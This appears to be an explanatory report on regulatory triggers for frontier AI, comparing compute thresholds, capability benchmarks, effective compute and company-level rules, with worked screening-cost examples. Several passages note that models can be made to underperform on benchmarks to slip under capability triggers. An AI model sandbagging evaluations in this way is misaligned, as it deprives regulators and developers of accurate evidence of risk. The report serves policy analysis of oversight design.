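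Some decisions have an absolute requirement, so adding up the ratings would not identify the best measure. For example, a regulator can't use user numbers to decide whom to contact before training starts, however well those numbers track harm, because the model has no users yet.

### Matching measures to decisions

| Decision | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers must notify a regulator | Planned training compute | Company size, to spare small developers |
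| Which models to test for dangerous capabilities | Training compute | Benchmark scores and number of users |
| Whether to release a model | Capability evaluations | Tests of safeguards, and evidence about likely attackers and defences |
| How strongly to secure a model's parameters | Planned training compute, then capability evaluations | Total parameters, for the size of the files |
| Which model to buy | Success rate and cost on the buyer's own tasks | Total parameters, if the buyer will run the model itself |
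| How much power to plan for | Number and type of chips | Active parameters and expected tokens, for a service |

**Notification.** According to Erben and colleagues, developers have an approximate parameter count 3 to 12 months before training, but a reliable compute estimate only once they commit the chips, a few days to two weeks before it starts. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers first notify the regulator at that point, then more fully when training ends, and again when the model is final. The first notification gives the regulator little information about risk, since there is no model to test. But the regulator could ask the developer to predict test results from early evaluations, and could impose extra requirements if the predictions turn out badly wrong.

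**Release.** Capability evaluations are the best starting point for deciding whether to release a model, but failing to find a dangerous capability is weaker evidence than finding one. Heim and Koessler note that it is difficult to prove that a capability is absent, and that small changes in a prompt can change the result. A model that fails a test may succeed once someone finds a better way to use it. The decision also depends on who will have access and how well the safeguards work.

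**Security.** Someone could steal a model before testing is finished, so its developer has to choose protections in advance. Heim and Koessler suggest strong security for training runs that use a lot of compute, which the developer could relax if tests later show that the model is not dangerous. The parameter count helps the developer estimate how long a thief would need to copy the model. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each occupy 2,000 GB, which would take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second. At 4 bits each, the copy would take a little over an hour. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore protect a large model better than a small one.

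Public benchmarks can help a buyer shortlist models, but the final choice should depend on how the models perform on the buyer's own tasks and on the cost of mistakes. Suppose model A costs $0.40 a task and succeeds 80% of the time, while model B costs $0.10 and succeeds 40% of the time. If each failure takes $1 worth of an employee's time to fix, the average total cost per task is $0.60 for A and $0.70 for B, despite B's lower price.

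**Power.** Total training compute helps estimate the energy a run will use, but the power it needs also depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish. The 16,384 H100 chips that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B draw up to 700 watts each, or about 11.5 megawatts together. If the servers, network and cooling use the same amount again, the site needs about 23 megawatts. Twice as many chips could finish in about half the time but would need twice the power. For a service that runs a trained model, planners can start from the computation per token. A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 10^17 operations per second to produce a million tokens per second. That takes roughly 1,000 H100s if each runs at a tenth of its peak speed.

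Some decisions don't require a measure of size. Heim and Koessler would base rules against discrimination in hiring mainly on how an employer uses a model, and would apply copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models regardless of their compute.

### A screening example

Where to put a threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to test a harmless one. In an invented example, developers release 200 models in a year, and 12 of them need close scrutiny. A low compute threshold flags 40 models and misses 2 of the 12, while a high one flags 15 and misses 4.

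The low line requires 25 more evaluations and catches 2 more of the models that need scrutiny, so it is the better choice if missing one of these models is more than 25 / 2 = 12.5 times as bad as running one more evaluation. This assumes that evaluations always detect a dangerous model. If they do so only 80% of the time, the low line catches 1.6 more on average, and the break-even ratio rises to about 15.6.

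The cost of a miss is the expected harm that an evaluation would have prevented. Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million, and each missed model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of damage that testing would have prevented. A miss then costs $20 million, so the low threshold is the better choice. Testing all 200 models would still not be worthwhile, because finding the last 2 missed models would take another 160 evaluations, which makes sense only if a miss costs more than $80 million.

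In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that technically skilled regulators could also reduce errors by granting quick exemptions. Suppose a quick review takes a tenth as much work as an evaluation and clears 20 of the 30 harmless models above the low line without clearing any dangerous ones. The total work falls from 40 evaluations to the equivalent of 24 (4 for the reviews and 20 for full evaluations). The low line is then better than the high one if missing a dangerous model is worse than having to run 4.5 evaluations.

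Suppose that three developers redesign their training so that three of the 12 models fall below the low line. The line then flags 37 models and misses 5 of the 12. The regulator responds by adding a second trigger. It runs benchmarks, each costing 2% as much as a full evaluation, on the 163 models below the line, and fully evaluates the 10 that score highest. These include 4 of the 5 missed models.

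| Design | Full evaluations | Models missed | Total cost in evaluations, if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| High line | 15 | 4 | 95 |
| Low line | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Low line, three models slip under | 37 | 5 | 137 |
| Same, with a second trigger | 47 | 1 | 70 |

The second trigger saves the equivalent of about 67 evaluations. If no developer had evaded the first trigger by staying under its threshold, the second would have flagged 7 models, including one of the 2 that the first missed, and saved only about 10 evaluations. The saving would also fall to about 10 if the three developers trained their models to do badly on the benchmarks. A second trigger is therefore most useful when developers can't evade it with the same methods they use to evade the first.

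### Compute first, evaluation second

Researchers disagree about how to design a regulatory trigger. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes three camps. One supports compute thresholds if regulators use them well, another rejects them as poor proxies for risk, and a third would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

Heim and Koessler would use compute to select models, and evaluations to decide what their developers must do. An article in Transformer supports this order because, without a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The largest companies could afford that, but many startups could not. The article limits its argument to dangers that current models do not yet pose.

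A regulator can set the threshold above, at or below the compute of today's leading models. A threshold above that level covers only a few models, but their abilities are the hardest to predict. Setting it below leaves a margin for error but covers many more harmless models. Heim and Koessler also suggest a margin of about tenfold for later improvements in post-training.

A compute threshold fails as a filter if models that used little compute turn out to be dangerous. Transformer gives the example of a threshold set between GPT-4's compute and the amount people expected GPT-5 to use. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so that threshold might have missed OpenAI's best model. Erben and colleagues describe a more general version. If developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with post-training that used little compute, capabilities would rise while total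 compute barely changed, and a threshold would no longer give early warning. They saw no sign of this in 2025, although OpenAI's o1 looks like a mild case.

Compute is still the most useful filter before training, when the main alternatives are a parameter count and facts about the company. Once a model exists, a regulator has less reason to rely on compute alone when deciding whether it should be tested.

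### A line that moves with the frontier

Erben and colleagues propose that the EU threshold target the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of a fixed level of capability. The regulator could set the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run, such as a tenth, or revise it after regular reviews.

Revising the compute threshold regularly keeps the workload manageable, because the regulator can decide roughly how many models it can examine and set the threshold to match. With a fixed threshold, the number is hard to predict. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their uncertainty ranges ran from 25 models to 2,007, too wide for any agency to plan its staffing. The regulator also has to allow for growth between reviews, which would be about a doubling over six months if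 frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

Raising the line does not make the models that fall below it any safer. Suppose the largest known run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the line is at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 10^26 is above it. If another company completes a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the line rises to 2 × 10^26 and the first model falls below it. Erben and colleagues would deal with such models through other rules, including the Commission's power to designate individual models, which the Commission can use only if it finds them.

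An automatic formula also gives the leading companies some control over the threshold, because they can choose when to disclose a large run. It makes planning harder for other developers, since a training run takes two to six months and the threshold could change before the run ends. For these reasons, Erben and colleagues favour continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, although their summary recommends reviews twice a year. They suggest publishing a projected range for future thresholds so that developers can plan.

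### Benchmark and capability triggers

A capability trigger can catch a model that became strong through distillation, better data or reasoning training, none of which adds much to its compute count. This kind of trigger also fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes such a trigger, designed for the EU. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, it combines a diverse set of existing benchmarks through principal components analysis. This technique finds the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the difference between models. The regulator can then compare models on one or a few numbers instead of dozens, and a developer who wants to lower the result has to make the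 model do badly on many tests. But like any combined score, it can hide a narrow danger, such as exceptional hacking ability in a model that is average at most other things.

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one that performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. Nobody has to choose a fixed score, but the number of systems covered depends on the speed of progress. When progress slows, the best score from a year ago is closer to today's best, so fewer systems qualify, even if they are just as dangerous.

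Rules triggered by a model's capabilities apply too late to guide decisions about training, and developers can make a model underperform on the tests. The legal position of a company near the threshold could also depend on a test that soon goes out of date. The industry submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* calls capability evaluations the best measure, but accepts compute for now because benchmarks saturate and change too quickly to give legal certainty. It asks for the compute threshold to be raised to 10^26 FLOP, with a capability test as an optional alternative.

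If developers decide whether to use an optional test, it can only shrink the group of models covered, because developers above the compute line would use it to avoid coverage and those below would have no reason to use it. The submission also proposes relaxing the benchmark condition for treating a modified model as no riskier than the original. The modified model would only have to score no higher than the original in a majority of categories, instead of on every benchmark. The submission suggests six categories, including advanced software engineering and autonomous planning. A model could improve greatly in both of those and still meet the condition if it scored no higher in the other four.

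### Effective compute in company policies

A model's effective compute is the amount its developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. If a new model uses three times as much compute as the last one, and its methods are twice as efficient, its effective compute is six times as high.

Developers have used effective compute to decide when to repeat their safety tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set the interval at a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for a sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning.

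Later policies relied less on a fixed multiple of compute. Anthropic's October 2024 version, which it replaced in February 2026, kept the factor of four but applied it to performance on automated tests in areas relevant to risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped the doubling rule and called for testing every frontier model the company planned to release. A rule based on release is simpler to follow, but on its own it would leave a model untested while employees used it internally.

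Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters less for deciding when to test a model than for setting a legal threshold. If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and quadruples in about six and a half months. If methods become six times as efficient each year, it quadruples in about five months. A company that tests at each quadrupling would therefore test about six weeks too early or too late if it used the wrong rate. If a regulator lowered a compute threshold each year to match the efficiency gains, the threshold after three years would be eight times higher under the slower rate than under the faster one.

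Heim and Koessler consider effective compute promising but recommend against using it in regulation for now. Researchers disagree about which performance to compare and when in training to measure it. Effective compute based on loss has much the same weakness as ordinary compute, and developers can game a version based on benchmarks in the same ways they can game the benchmarks themselves. A company can choose one definition and apply it consistently to its own models, but a regulator would have to compare companies that may have chosen different definitions.

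### Rules for companies instead of models

An entity-based rule applies to a company based on its revenue, spending or another fact about the organisation. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed such rules for frontier AI in 2025. They also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with many others. The paper explains why examining models one at a time is not enough, though it does not argue for a particular legal trigger.

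Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of AI systems, computing hardware and the way a company is run. An auditor who tests only the released model could miss poor protection against theft, a more capable model that employees already use, or managers who ignore warnings. Company-level rules also avoid some hard questions about what counts as one model. Erben and colleagues expect these questions to get harder as developers update models continuously and build them from parts of others. A company-level rule could still cover a company that split its work among ten models, each just below a compute threshold.

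It is hard to choose what should trigger a company-level rule. A new laboratory with wealthy investors may train powerful models for years before it earns much, so a revenue threshold would not cover it. A threshold on AI research spending probably would, but regulators would have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count. Neither threshold would cover a small group that makes an existing open model better at one dangerous task. Company-level rules are therefore best suited to duties that concern the whole organisation, such as security, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

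### Combining triggers

Two triggers can work as alternatives, so that either one is enough, or as joint conditions, so that a rule applies only when a model meets both. The choice has a large effect on errors. As an invented example, suppose each trigger misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 15% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
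|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 20% | 15% |
| Either trigger is enough | 4% | 28% |
| Both triggers required | 36% | 2% |

In practice, errors overlap because a model with little training compute often has low benchmark scores too. A second trigger therefore usually helps less than these figures suggest, and it helps most if it measures something different. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability evaluations to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. The Joint Research Centre (2025) likewise presents Röttger and colleagues' user-based trigger as a complement to compute, capabilities and safety benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues mention one threshold for general capability and separate ones for particular dangers, where meeting any one would qualify a model for an audit. A specialised biology model could then qualify despite poor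 general scores.

Using alternative triggers creates more work, and Brundage and colleagues warn that too much demand for audits could encourage auditors to produce poor ones quickly. Alternative triggers also make the law less predictable if one of them is vague. Transformer defends a rule covering models above a compute or cost threshold, and models with capabilities similar to those above the compute threshold, but admits that the last part is "a bit of a fudge". A developer can calculate its compute before training, but can't know whether a regulator will later judge its model similar enough.

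To protect small developers, California and New York apply their strictest duties only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. But a company with high revenue can avoid these duties by keeping its model just below the compute threshold, and a well-funded company with little revenue can train a model of any size without triggering them.
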